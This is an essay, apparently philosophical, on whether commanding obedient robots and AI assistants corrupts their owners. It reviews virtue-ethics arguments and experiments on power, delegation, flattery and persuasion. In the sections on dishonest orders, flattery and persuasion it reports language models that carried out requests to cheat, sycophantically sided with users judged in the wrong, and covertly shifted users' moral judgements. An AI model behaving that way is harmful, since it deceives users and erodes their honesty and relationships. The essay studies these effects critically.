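Another, stronger objection from Coeckelbergh is that Sparrow's argument still depends on what robots are. Philosophers turned to virtue ethics partly because it let them judge how people treat robots without first settling that question, but Sparrow denies that kindness to a robot is a virtue because robots feel nothing. Coeckelbergh then asks who gets to decide what is real. Companies sell robots as friends and companions, while critics insist that they are only machines. He points out that white men once confidently denied that women, non-white people, children and animals had the needs they in fact had.

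That history is a good reason to be careful about what we say machines lack, but it doesn't show that a present-day robot dog enjoys its treats. The objection also affects only half of Sparrow's view. He can still condemn the man with the baseball bat, without knowing anything about the robot's inner life, because the man enjoys what he is doing.

### Where the contempt comes from

In *How to Use Virtue Ethics for Thinking About the Moral Standing of Social Robots*, Coeckelbergh (2020) criticizes writers on the subject for focusing too much on individuals. He borrows Alasdair MacIntyre's idea of a practice, which is a cooperative activity, such as nursing, with a history and its own standards of excellence. People learn virtues by taking part in practices, and they can learn vices the same way. Coeckelbergh suggests that a child who kicks a robot may have learned at home, at school or at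 the football club to treat animals and other children violently too.

Coeckelbergh takes from the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu the idea that a society's order becomes bodily habit, so that people stand, move and speak in ways nobody explicitly taught them. In his phrase, society choreographs the kick. When people at an electronics festival vandalised a sex robot called Samantha, the engineer behind it called them barbarians. Coeckelbergh would also ask about the practices in which men learn to use women as if they were machines. He doesn't think social influence excuses anybody, and he adds that a society can help people unlearn a vice as well as teach it.

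This account explains why the butlers' colour matters, which Sparrow's leaves out. If a man were polite to a green robot and beat a purple one, we might think him cruel or very odd, but we wouldn't call him a racist. Black and white are different because white people owned black people and spoke to them as this man speaks to his machine. His swearing at a robot can express contempt for black people only because of that history.

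The same point applies to giving orders. A programmer who types commands into a computer isn't acting as a master, because people have always operated machines that way, but someone who rings a bell for a robot in a maid's uniform is copying a way of treating servants. Talking to an AI assistant is somewhere in between. People give it commands as they do with machines, but they also use the whole sentences, and sometimes the tone, that they would use with a secretary.

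Coeckelbergh insists that he is interpreting what people do now, not predicting how they will treat humans later. But if he says that a child kicks robots because of what happened at home, he is making a causal claim about the past. He could be wrong in any particular case, since plenty of children from gentle homes kick robots to see what will happen.

### What observers condemn

Sparrow regretted that he had not been able to test how many people share his intuitions. Wang, Bartneck and colleagues ran the first experiment to do so, reported in *Ethical Asymmetry in Human-Robot Interaction* (2026). They wrote 40 short stories about people dealing with robots, arranged in ten levels from the least to the most morally permissible. Each level had one story for each of four virtues: prudence, justice, courage and temperance. In one of the worst stories, a man rapes a humanoid robot while it cries.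 Near the other end, a woman shares her umbrella with a robot that can't get wet.

Each of the 146 American participants read the four stories at a single level. They rated each character on 24 statements, six for each virtue, and then answered three questions about how permissible the character's behaviour was. If Sparrow is right that people condemn freely but hold back praise, a graph of the character ratings against permissibility should be steep for bad actions and flatten for good ones. Wang and colleagues found that a cubic curve fitted best for all four virtues. They describe this curve as symmetrical and conclude that participants praised kind behaviour as much as they condemned cruel behaviour.

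This result is weaker evidence against Sparrow than it seems. Every cubic curve is symmetrical about the point where its bend changes direction, so the cubic's better fit doesn't show that praise matches blame unless that point falls at the neutral middle of the scale. The experiment also produced better evidence against Sparrow's view. A curve with a single bend, the shape his view predicts, fitted hardly any better than a straight line. For courage, the bent curve explained 49.2 percent of the variation in ratings and the straight line explained 48.9 percent.

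The permissibility scale is a more serious problem. Its three questions asked how permissible the behaviour was, how right or wrong it was, and how much blame or praise it deserved. Answers to such similar questions should agree closely. Researchers measure this agreement with Cronbach's alpha, which is 1 when the answers agree perfectly, and they usually want at least 0.7. Here it was only 0.288, so the average of the three answers is unreliable, and Wang and colleagues plotted all their curves against it. One question also asked about praise. If participants were reluctant to praise kindness to robots, this could have lowered both of the scores on the graph and left the line between them straight.

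The stories and statements also fit Sparrow's claim only loosely. Several stories involve harm to people. In one, a man removes a robot's safety limit and a worker gets hurt. In another, a man shuts a lift door on a robot that is pushing a baby. Readers could condemn these men without caring how anyone treats robots. Most of the statements about character were about things like setting challenging goals and asking for advice. A few were about helping others, but none mentioned cruelty. In any case, participants seem to have rated each person as good or bad overall, without distinguishing between the virtues.

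Even a perfect version of this experiment would measure what observers think of a person, not what the person is like. Sparrow's claim is about how we ought to judge, so he could reply that people who admire the owner of a pampered robot dog are mistaken. But that reply would weaken his own case, which begins from intuitions he believed were fairly widely shared.

In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) asked about behaviour closer to everyday life. They had 589 Americans rate how acceptable various actions were from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral. Twenty of the actions were ways of treating an AI. Being consistently rude and insulting to a voice assistant such as Siri or Alexa scored 2.82, the sixth lowest of the twenty. The five that scored lower all involved deceiving an AI or forcing it to do something, and several, such as training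 an AI on false data, could easily hurt people as well. People disapproved of rudeness to a voice assistant even though it hurts nobody in any obvious way.

Thanking an AI assistant and treating it courteously scored 6.01, the highest of the 100 actions in the survey. This doesn't refute Sparrow, because people can find an action, such as watering plants, completely acceptable without finding it admirable.

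Participants gave 4.75 to deleting an AI companion that says it has feelings and asks its owner not to "kill" it, and 5.24 to an organisation shutting down an AI that claims to be conscious. If they had been worried mainly about the AI, they should have minded ending its existence more than insulting it. Many of them seem to object to contemptuous behaviour itself, whatever it does to its target. They don't appear to object much to human control. Eriksson and colleagues cite a 2023 Sentience Institute survey in which 71 percent of Americans said that sentient AIs deserve respectful treatment and 85 percent said that AIs should remain subservient to humans.

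Participants were less comfortable with outright ownership. They rated a workplace that treats an AI of humanlike intelligence as property to buy, sell or discard at will at 3.65, slightly below neutral. None of the twenty items described someone who simply gives an assistant polite orders, so the survey doesn't show what people would think of that.

### Machines that seem human and belong to someone

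Cappuccio, Peeters and McDonald (2019), in *Sympathy for Dolores*, come closest to saying that command itself is the vice. Like Hegel, they think that people's sense of who they are depends on how others recognise them. A social robot can't recognise anyone, but it behaves as if it did, and its owner responds with real feelings. Because the robot seems loyal and does as he says, they expect the owner to develop a sense of entitlement and see himself as someone who deserves to be obeyed.

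Cappuccio and colleagues observe that people who hold authority over others usually need some wisdom or expertise and have to answer for what they do, while a robot's owner needs only to be human. He resembles the boy in Mill's account, who feels superior without having done anything to earn it. Cappuccio and colleagues think the people most at risk are insecure people who constantly seek confirmation from others. The robot never judges them, and over time they may come to expect that they will never feel challenged by anybody.

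They don't think every harsh act toward a robot is a sign of vice, because it depends on the relationship the person has formed with the machine. A worker whose job is to kick walking prototypes to test their balance has no social relationship with them and does nothing wrong by feeling nothing. But they advise parents who can no longer afford to maintain a child's robot dog to go carefully, and perhaps to hold a funeral.

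This leads Cappuccio and colleagues to a paradox they call "anthropomorphizing while dehumanizing". Companies design social robots to seem like people but sell them as property that will obey. The owner is supposed to become attached to his robot, but also to use it as a mere instrument and throw it away when he has finished with it. They consider two solutions and find problems with both. Designers could make robots less humanlike, but then a child or a disabled patient might not trust them. Or designers could encourage owners to feel more care and respect for their robots, but owners might become too attached, and they would feel the contradiction more sharply for as long as the robots remained their property.

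They even suggest that robot servants could corrupt people more than human slaves did. A slaveholder should at least feel that his treatment of his slaves is open to question. A robot's owner can enjoy being master just as much, but he knows that his servant feels nothing, so no sense of responsibility restrains him. Douglass's account of Sophia Auld gives some reason to doubt this, since her knowledge that he was human made her harsher. A guilty conscience restrains some people and hardens others, and we don't know which effect was more common among slaveholders.

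Cappuccio and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence of how this corruption develops. They also predict what will happen to people who own robots, so an owner who never became entitled would be a counterexample to their account. They therefore give up the main advantage of Sparrow's approach, which is that his judgment of the cruel man doesn't depend on what the man does next.

This worry can be restated without the prediction. There may already be something wrong with a person who wants his servant to seem human because he enjoys its deference. A rough test is whether he would miss the deference if a plain machine did the work equally well. Many people talk to an AI assistant only because ordinary language is the easiest way to explain what they want, and they would be glad to lose its compliments. Someone who would feel deprived without its eagerness to please wants to be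 a master, and that is a fault even if he is never cruel or rude. But the fault is in what he wants, so another person could give the same orders without it.

### The designers of willing servants

The philosopher Bartek Chomanski attributes the vice to the people who make AI servants. He considers AI that has humanlike intelligence, a moral character and its own idea of a good life, and is programmed to want to serve humans above almost everything else. He concedes to Petersen that such servants might bring more benefit than harm and would be fully autonomous on some accounts of autonomy, although Bales argues that designing them this way violates their autonomy. Chomanski still thinks that building them would be wrong, because it shows manipulativeness.

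Chomanski takes his account of manipulativeness from the philosopher Marcia Baron, who developed it from Aristotle. A manipulative person is too ready to arrange things so that others will do what he wants, and he misjudges how much he may steer them and toward what ends. The makers of a willing servant arrange its mind so that it could hardly bring itself to choose any other life. They leave it able to reason about how to live, but make sure its reasoning will almost never matter. Chomanski thinks they would still be manipulative if the servant chose service in only 80 cases out of 100, though he admits that any exact threshold may be arbitrary.

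We don't usually call parents manipulative for shaping what their children want, but we might well say it of a father who wanted his son to take over the family shop and raised him so that he could never seriously consider anything else. Even if the son were happy running the shop, the father would have made a decision that wasn't his to make. This objection answers Petersen better than one about the servant's welfare, since Petersen's laundry robot is content.

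The vice here is closer to command than to ordinary cruelty or contempt, because the designers may wish their creation well. In one way it goes further than command, since the designers decide what the servant will want before it exists. Frederick Douglass's masters could not do this, so they used whips to force obedience from people who would rather have disobeyed.

Chomanski's argument requires somebody to manipulate. Programming a machine that has no reasons or choices of its own is no more manipulative than setting a thermostat, so his argument doesn't apply to simple machines, unlike Sparrow's, which applies to any machine that helps its owner imagine a victim. The makers of a simple robot can still be manipulative toward its buyers, if they give it sighs and loyal glances so that lonely people become attached to it.

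Baron thinks that manipulativeness is always a fault but that preventing serious harm can sometimes justify it. Designers who make a powerful AI corrigible could appeal to that, even if the AI is a person. In a later article, *Should the State Prohibit the Production of Artificial Persons?*, Chomanski lists manipulativeness among the main objections to making servile AI persons, but he argues that the wrongness of making them isn't enough reason for the state to criminalize it.

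His argument also shifts the vice from the people who command a willing servant to the people who design it. A user hasn't designed the servant's desires, but by paying for it he supports those who did, much as a customer can share in the fault of a dishonest business. The line between user and designer is less clear when an owner can change his assistant's personality. An owner who adjusts it until it never disagrees with him does some of the designing himself, and if it has a mind of its own, he is also manipulating it.

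## What experiments show about power, obedient machines and conduct

A direct test of the corruption argument would give people obedient machines to command and then track how those people treated others. Nobody appears to have done this for long enough to learn much. Psychologists and economists have instead tested separate steps in the argument, mostly in experiments lasting an hour or less. Because a vice is a lasting disposition, these experiments can show at most how one might begin.

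### Power over people

In 1972 the psychologist David Kipnis asked 28 business students to manage workers in a simulated company. Half could raise or cut pay or transfer workers, while the other half could only persuade (MacLellan, 2013, *Replication of Kipnis' "Does Power Corrupt?"*). The managers with powers made 198 attempts to influence their workers and relied on persuasion in only 32 of them. This isn't very surprising, since people usually offer raises when they can.

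The managers with powers rated their workers lower than the other managers did, and were much less likely to believe that the workers had worked hard of their own accord. Only 35 percent wanted to meet their workers for a coffee or a Coke, compared with 79 percent of the managers without powers.

Kipnis had invented the workers and fixed their output in advance, so both groups were judging the same performance by people who didn't exist. Like the slaveholder whose valet is secretly an automaton, the managers came to look down on someone with no inner life. But they believed they were dealing with people. A manager who decides that his workers care only about money may be wronging them, whereas someone who decides that his chatbot works only because engineers trained it to is right. The experiment was also small, with about 14 managers in each group, so the difference over coffee amounts to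 six people.

MacLellan looked for a replication, found none, and ran his own pilot with seven students, who supervised two imaginary Sudoku solvers by email. Only one manager in each group threatened a worker, and MacLellan suggested that managers had become more reluctant to use power since 1972. But he counted only threats. All four managers with powers offered their workers a raise, which Kipnis had counted as a use of power. Three of the seven students also openly doubted that the workers existed. The pilot therefore neither confirms nor overturns Kipnis's result.

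Later researchers asked whether power changes people or brings out traits they already have. In *Does power corrupt or enable?* (2012), Katherine DeCelles and colleagues measured "moral identity", meaning how central traits such as fairness and caring are to a person's sense of self. In one of their experiments, described in Smithsonian Magazine's *Why Power Corrupts*, 102 undergraduates wrote about either a time they had felt powerful or an ordinary day. Each could then take up to ten points from a shared pool of 500. More points gave a better chance of winning $100, but if people took too many, nobody could win. Students who had written about an ordinary day took about 6.5 points, whatever their moral identity. Among those who had written about power, students with a weak moral identity took 7.5 points and those with a strong one took 5.5.

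If that result is right, commanding an obedient machine might make selfish people worse and decent people slightly better. Channing's claim that power corrupts everyone to some degree would then be wrong. But the students spent only a few minutes remembering having power, and DeCelles and colleagues treated moral identity as fixed. Douglass thought that years of mastery had worn away Sophia Auld's decency itself, and such a short experiment couldn't detect that. The researchers also surveyed 173 working adults. Assertive people with a weak moral identity were more likely to say they had cheated their employer that week, but the survey can't show that feeling powerful caused the cheating.

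George Lamprinakos and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2024. In a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, they report that power can increase or decrease cheating, depending on what people were already thinking about cheating when they began to feel powerful.

### What has replicated

Many of these experiments make people feel powerful by having them recall a time they had power, and the method has a poor record. In a well-known study from 2006, Adam Galinsky and colleagues asked people to draw a capital E on their own foreheads. Those who had recalled having power were more likely to draw it so that it read correctly to themselves and backwards to everyone else. The researchers took this as a sign that power makes people less likely to consider how things look to others. FORRT's *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, an entry in an online record of replications,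 lists one attempt to repeat the finding, by a large group of laboratories, and it failed. Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk (2017), in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1*, tried again with American and British participants. They estimated an odds ratio of 0.85, where 1 would mean no effect, with a margin of error from 0.55 to 1.33, so power might have a moderate effect in either direction, or none.

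The method may fail even earlier, by not making people feel powerful. Standard techniques failed to do so in two of the three preregistered studies in *Does the Sense of Power Influence Reputational Concern?*. Galinsky and some of his collaborators have defended the research. Lammers, Dubois and colleagues (2017) argue in *Ease of Retrieval Moderates the Effects of Power* that the results depend on how easily people can recall an occasion when they had power. That may be true, but it makes the original claim harder to refute, because a failed replication can always be attributed to participants' difficulty remembering.

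Reviews that combine many studies give a somewhat firmer picture. The largest, *The approach-inhibition theory of power* (2025), covers 813 samples and 269,534 people. It supports the theory that power makes people pay more attention to rewards and act with less restraint. People who act with less restraint may be quicker to help as well as quicker to lose their temper. Across 132 samples, Zhang and Wei (2023) found more unethical behaviour among people with power but less among people with status, meaning the respect of others. An AI's owner gets obedience from it without earning anyone's respect, so his position is closer to power without status.

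*The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) combined 106 results from 14,871 people whom experimenters had made to feel powerful or powerless. Overall, feeling powerful made no significant difference to how generous or helpful people were. But when others could see what they did, those who felt powerful behaved better by 0.75 standard deviations, a fairly large effect. When nobody could see, they behaved worse by 0.37, though this could be due to chance. The pattern fits Douglass's observation that slaveholders were milder in Baltimore, where the neighbours could hear. If it is real, it would also be a reason to worry about assistants that people command in private.

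This difference is uncertain because only ten results come from visible behaviour. Two of them have the same group sizes and share of women as two others, so Zhu and colleagues may have counted some people twice. Their appendix also reports several negative effects with error ranges that contain only positive numbers.

All of this research concerns power over people, but an obedient machine gives its user something slightly different. In 2009, Joris Lammers, Janka Stoker and Diederik Stapel distinguished social power, which is influence over others, from personal power, which is freedom from others' influence. An AI assistant mainly gives personal power to its user, who no longer needs to ask a colleague for help or accept the colleague's conditions. In the 2009 research, the two kinds of power had opposite effects on stereotyping. *Replication of Study 1 in “Differentiating Social and Personal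 Power”* tested this with a larger sample of 295 people. Those with personal power did stereotype others more than those with social power did, but neither group differed significantly from people with no special power, and the effects were much smaller than in the original study. So there is little evidence that freedom from other people's influence makes anyone worse.

### Giving dishonest orders

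Experiments on delegation test the corruption argument more directly because the participants give orders to machines. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) used a standard test of honesty in which participants saw a die roll and earned more money for reporting a higher number. Some participants reported the rolls themselves, while others had a machine do it.

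The researchers varied how people instructed the machine, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. Some people specified the number the machine should report for each roll. Others trained it by choosing the records of an honest player, an occasional cheat or someone who always claimed a six. The rest chose a setting on a seven-point scale from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

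When people reported their own rolls, about 95 percent were honest. RANEPA (2025), a Russian academy, says in its digest of the study that this fell to between 12 and 16 percent when they delegated. That figure applies to people who used the scale. Among those who had to spell out the rules, about three quarters stayed honest. The machine was equally obedient in every condition, so obedience can't explain most of the difference. People cheated most when they could get a false report without asking for one. An earlier version of the paper, *Experimental evidence that delegating to intelligent machines can increase dishonest behaviour*, reports that the results were the same whether people chose to delegate or had to, so the effect wasn't simply due to dishonest people choosing to use the machine.

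Köbis and colleagues also had people write instructions in ordinary language, either to a large language model or to another person. People did not consistently ask the machine to cheat more than the human, but the machine was much more likely to cheat when asked. When the instructions were to cheat as much as possible, most human agents refused, even though refusing cost them money, while most of the models complied. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and newer ones may refuse more often.

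In this comparison, the people who gave orders to machines were no worse than those who gave orders to humans. They got more of the dishonesty they asked for because there was no human who might refuse. This is a reason to worry about obedient machines, but it isn't yet evidence that they corrupt anyone. Such machines could corrupt people if those who get away with dishonest requests go on to make more of them. To test for a lasting effect, the researchers could have asked participants to report some rolls themselves afterwards and checked whether those who had used the profit scale lied more often.

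### Flattery

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that AI can make people behave worse toward one another. The researchers measured how often 11 AI models approve of what users have done. On requests for general advice, human advisers approved 39 percent of the time, and the models approved about 48 percentage points more often. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51 percent of cases.

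They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, people imagined being one of the condemned authors and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people talked to a chatbot for eight rounds about a real quarrel of their own, and the chatbot either supported or criticised them. All participants then rated how far they thought they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise put things right.

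| Experiment | Participants | Change in feeling "in the right" | Change in willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined quarrel, reply labelled human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real quarrel, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The changes are differences, in points on a seven-point scale, between people who got a flattering reply and people who got a critical one. They are much smaller for real quarrels, probably because people already had firm opinions about them. Participants also wrote a letter to the other person in the quarrel. About 75 percent of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had received flattery. A written apology is closer to conduct than a rating is, although the researchers don't know whether anyone later reconciled.

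The experiments had no neutral condition. Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies, but people often took them as approval. So we can't tell whether flattery made people more stubborn or criticism made them humbler. The difference may not matter much in practice, since someone who consults a flatterer misses the criticism either way.

Labelling the reply as AI or human made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. People trusted advice less when they thought it came from an AI, but it affected them just as much. A warm, humanlike tone didn't matter either. The harm therefore seems to come from being told one was right, and a human flatterer would probably do as much harm per conversation. But few people have a human flatterer available at any hour, and even the husband Mill describes, who deteriorates as king of his company, had his admirer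 only at home.

The participants asked the AI for advice but did not command it to agree with them, and the researchers had arranged its answers. An obedient assistant would also criticise its user if told to, but people may seldom give that instruction. Participants who received flattery rated the replies as better, trusted the AI more, and were 13 percent more willing to use it again. If people can choose how agreeable their assistants are, many will probably choose flattering ones, which make them less likely to apologise.

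### Persuasion

An AI can also change people's moral opinions by arguing with them. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale, such as a manager promoting a relative despite her poor performance. The participants then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that had been secretly instructed to change their ratings. It argued for leniency on acts they had rated above five and for strictness on acts they had rated below five. They discussed four other acts with a chatbot that avoided moral questions.

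Among the 47 people who returned two weeks later, ratings of the acts that the chatbot had excused fell from 7.48 to 6.98 just after the conversation and to 6.81 at the follow-up. Only 26 people had rated any act below five, and their ratings of those acts rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and then to 4.67. Ratings of the acts in the neutral conversations barely changed. The effect on how severely people wanted to punish wrongdoers was small and, overall, had disappeared after two weeks.

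The chatbot always pushed people toward the middle of the scale, which is also where extreme ratings tend to drift when people answer the same question twice. The neutral conversations don't fully control for this drift, because they covered acts with both high and low ratings, whose drifts would cancel out. Teng and colleagues say that further analyses rule out drift as the explanation. Participants found both chatbots equally likeable and convincing, and Teng and colleagues infer from this that they didn't notice the persuasion, but someone can notice an argument and still like the person making it.

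Even if the results hold up, they don't show that commanding AI corrupts people. Teng's participants weren't giving orders, and the chatbot was following instructions to pursue a goal that they hadn't set and didn't know about. Whoever wrote those instructions could make people stricter as easily as more lenient, as the author of a persuasive book could. If commanding corrupts people, it should make them worse even when the machine never expresses an opinion, and whatever its designers intend. Persuasion could even counteract the corrupting effect of command, for example if an obedient assistant persuaded its owner to be more patient with his children.

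### From machines to people

The corruption argument, applied to conduct, predicts that people who command machines will start treating other people the same way. The evidence for this is much thinner than the evidence about flattery. Since the first smart speakers, parents have worried that children who bark orders at Alexa will bark orders at everyone. In 2021 Alexis Hiniker and colleagues at the University of Washington tested how easily children carry a habit from a machine over to people. A character on a tablet taught 22 children aged five to ten to say "bungo" whenever it spoke too slowly, which they readily did. Most of them also tried the word on their parents when the parents spoke slowly, often as a joke about robots. Few used it when a researcher they had just met spoke slowly, and many waited politely for her to finish.

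The children learned within minutes to give orders with a playful nonsense word, but they were careful about whom they used it on. This supports Petersen's view that people can tell who wants what. However, they were most willing to use the word on their own parents, and the corruption argument is mostly about how people behave at home, where others have to put up with them. Using the word is also not much like being rude, and an afternoon is too short to reveal effects that might build up over a childhood.

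James Gaskin and Nathan Burton of Brigham Young University surveyed a few hundred adults in 2019 and found no link between being curt with digital assistants and being curt with other people, though they had expected one. In a 2025 experiment, Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano randomly assigned 183 people to spend ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with a companion chatbot or playing word games. Overall, the chatbot had no significant effect on their relationships with other people. But the participants were chatting with it, not giving it orders, and they reported on their own relationships. If Montesquieu was right that masters don't notice themselves getting worse, they would not have reported the change.

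Hye-young Kim and Ann McGill did find harm to people. In their experiments, reported in *AI-induced dehumanization* (2025), participants who saw a machine as having social and emotional abilities went on to regard human beings as less human and became more willing to accept poor treatment of them. Participants didn't need to command or mistreat the machine for this to happen. If this result holds up, making assistants seem more like persons could harm people's attitudes to each other even if everyone treated the assistants well. That would support Flattery's proposal that designers should make robots seem less sentient.

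### The dispute over violent games

Violent video games are the closest parallel that researchers have studied for a long time. Players know that their victims aren't real and that they can't be punished for what they do to them, and some play for hours a day. After decades of research, psychologists still disagree about whether the games make people more aggressive.

In 2010 Craig Anderson and colleagues combined studies of more than 130,000 people and concluded that violent games increase aggression and reduce empathy. Joseph Hilgard and colleagues reanalysed the data in 2017 and argued that the experimental evidence looked stronger than it was, because studies that find no effect often go unpublished. Critics also distrust the laboratory measures, such as how loud a blast of noise a player chooses for an opponent, because nobody knows how well they predict physical aggression outside the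 laboratory.

Studies outside the laboratory disagree with one another too. In 2018, Anna Prescott and colleagues combined 24 studies that had followed more than 17,000 young people over time. Those who played violent games became slightly more physically aggressive, with a correlation of about 0.1, even after allowing for how aggressive they had been at the start. A year later, Andrew Przybylski and Netta Weinstein reported no link in a study of about 1,000 British teenagers. They had fixed their methods of analysis in advance and asked parents, not players, about aggression. In 2020, the American Psychological Association said that violent games have a small association with behaviour such as yelling and pushing, but that there isn't enough evidence to connect them with violence.

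In the experiment most relevant to AI, Simone Kühn and colleagues randomly assigned 77 adults to play the violent game *Grand Theft Auto V* every day for two months, the peaceful game *The Sims 3*, or no game. The violent game didn't make people more aggressive or less empathetic.

The research on violent games suggests that any spillover from commanding AI to how people treat each other will be small and hard to measure. It doesn't rule one out, because a game is plainly separate from the rest of life, while a person may speak to an AI assistant and a human secretary in the same words, within the same minute and for the same purpose. Habits should pass more easily between situations that are so alike.

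### Selection without corruption

In *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, Ao and Wu (2026) present a mathematical model in which a society can become more selfish without any of its members changing. Some people are selfish, and others will cooperate if they expect cooperation in return. Each person acts through an AI, which either leaves its user free to cheat or permits only cooperation. The restricted AI lets well-meaning people prove that they can be trusted, so people who would otherwise have been too wary begin to cooperate. But selfish people can also see who is unable to cheat them back, and they take advantage. They earn more, and Ao and Wu assume that preferences that earn more become more common. The cooperative share of the population shrinks until nobody wants the restricted AI. This decline need not happen if people can refuse to deal with anyone whose AI leaves him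 free to cheat.

Ao and Wu stress that this is not "a within-person erosion of moral preferences", but the two could look the same in surveys. If people in 2040 are more selfish than people today, obedient AI might have corrupted them, or selfish people might have prospered. Distinguishing between these explanations requires a study that follows the same people over time.

### A direct test

There is fairly good experimental evidence that people cheat more when they can hand the task to a machine without explicitly telling it to lie, and that flattery makes people less willing to make up after a quarrel. The evidence that having power over others makes people behave worse is mixed, and the evidence for spillover of any kind is weak. There is no experimental evidence for or against the central claim that being obeyed by something one knows to be a machine gradually makes a person worse.

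A direct test would randomly assign people to use one of two assistants for a year. The servile assistant would do whatever it safely could, put up with any treatment and apologise for its mistakes. The self-respecting one would be just as capable but would object to insults, sometimes ask for a reason, and occasionally decline a request or end a conversation. Both would have to be equally frank about the user's faults, or the researchers might only rediscover the effects of flattery. A third group could use the same AI through menus and buttons, to test whether giving orders in conversation matters.

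The researchers would then measure how participants treated people. They could ask spouses and colleagues how often the participant interrupted, lost his temper or accepted a refusal, without telling them which assistant he had used. They could also stage small frustrations, such as a helper who gets an order wrong twice or politely refuses a favour. They should take the same measurements before the year begins, because DeCelles's results suggest that people of different character may change in opposite directions.

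Such a study would have to be large. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups, researchers need roughly 16/*d*² people in each. A correlation of 0.1, like the one Prescott and colleagues found for games, corresponds to a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations, which requires 400 people per group. An effect half that size would require 1,600. The study would have to enroll more people than this because some would drop out, probably at different rates in the two groups. People who prefer an assistant that flatters them may also prefer one that never refuses, and those given the self-respecting assistant could switch to another app without telling the researchers. The researchers would need to count everyone in the group to which they were first assigned, even those who stopped using the assistant. Otherwise, they could mistake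 differences in patience between the remaining users for effects of the assistant.

If the two groups treated people equally well after a year, that would be strong evidence against the claim that commanding machines quickly makes ordinary adults treat others worse. It would be weaker evidence about children who grow up imitating their parents, as Jefferson's did. To test the effect on children, a trial would have to assign assistants to whole families and run for most of a childhood.

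## Whether a servant can be commanded well

An owner could accept everything Douglass said about bad masters and resolve to be a good one. If commanding doesn't corrupt good masters, people can keep using obedient machines and need only change how they treat them. Philosophers long ago advised masters on how to treat those they commanded.

### Kind masters

In *Letter 47*, Seneca praises his friend Lucilius for treating his slaves as friends. Other rich Romans gorged themselves while their slaves stood by all night, hungry and silent, and were beaten for a cough or a sneeze. Seneca tells Lucilius to treat those below him as he would want those above to treat him, and to share his table with slaves of good character. He doesn't propose freeing any slaves, and when he imagines a critic accusing him of inciting them to claim their liberty, he answers only that they should respect their master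 rather than fear him.

Most of Seneca's reasons for treating slaves well don't apply to a machine that feels nothing. He says that slaves are human beings, that bad luck could make a slave of anyone, and that well-treated slaves used to risk their lives for their masters. But he also says that luxury spoils masters until anything that fails to meet their wishes enrages them. This could happen to a machine's owner too, and Seneca's advice doesn't obviously prevent it. A slave who dines with his master still does what the master wants, so the master gets no more practice at not getting his way.

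Abolitionists objected that even a kind master holds unaccountable power. In Harriet Beecher Stowe's novel *Uncle Tom's Cabin* (1852), Augustine St. Clare is witty, gentle and ashamed of slavery. He promises to free Tom but puts off finishing the paperwork. Then he dies suddenly, and his widow has Tom sold at auction to a brutal planter. Stowe mainly shows that Tom's safety depends on one man's good will and survival. But St. Clare is also at fault. His kindness doesn't stop him from delaying his promise, and he faces no consequences for the delay because Tom has no way to hold him to it.

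A machine that can't be wronged doesn't benefit from its owner's kindness, so only the point about St. Clare applies to it. Kindness rules out cruelty, and perhaps open contempt, but a considerate owner can still be careless, slow to admit mistakes and used to getting his way. A man who is patient only because other people would punish him for losing his temper isn't really patient, but many people start to learn patience that way.

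### Owning a tool and knowing it

Kindness may also be the wrong thing to ask for if there is nobody to be kind to. In *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010), Joanna Bryson argues that having servants is good and useful as long as it dehumanises no one, and that a robot can be a servant without being a person. She also argues that it is right and natural for people to own robots, but wrong to let people think that their robots are persons. By "slaves" she means "servants you own", not people you own, and she counts any digital assistant that listens and talks as a robot.

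Bryson, a computer scientist, worked in the 1990s on a humanoid robot that didn't function at all, but colleagues kept telling her it would be unethical to unplug it. She thinks this sort of generosity harms people. People can form only so many relationships, so spending time with a robot leaves them less time for each other. Institutions can also use machines to avoid responsibility. When a train fails to stop at an unstaffed station at six on a Sunday morning, nobody is there to apologise or to find the passengers a taxi to the airport.

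She places the main duty on robot builders, who must make robots that their owners owe nothing. She says they should back up a robot's memory off-site and mass-produce its body, so that no one would hesitate to save a human from a fire instead of the robot. They should avoid making it look human if possible, and give its owner access to the program as well as the friendly interface. For people who dislike having any kind of servant, she suggests thinking of the robot as an extension of their own minds.

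Her advice works well against the cruelty and contempt that Sparrow describes. An owner who sees only a tool isn't imagining a victim, and he has no reason to think less of people because a tool obeys him. Her advice probably helps less with flattery, which swayed the people in Cheng's experiments even when they thought it came from an AI.

Bryson thinks people should have unaccountable power over their robots, and this doesn't worry her. She wonders whether those who want robots as peers really want "a fairy god-parent smarter than themselves" whom they can still boss around. She considers this narcissism "probably mostly harmless", apart from the time it wastes. According to the corruption argument, it does more harm than that, and Bryson doesn't explain why it wouldn't.

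Bryson came to regret the word "slave". She writes on her blog that she had assumed everyone agreed humans cannot be slaves, so she thought the word made it plain that robots aren't human. She realised that nobody can use it without invoking its human history, and stopped using the line in talks. The change matters for character as well as tact. Someone who thinks of his assistant as a slave may start to imagine himself as a slaveholder, and if he enjoys that, he has the fault her advice was supposed to prevent. The word "tool" carries much less of this risk.

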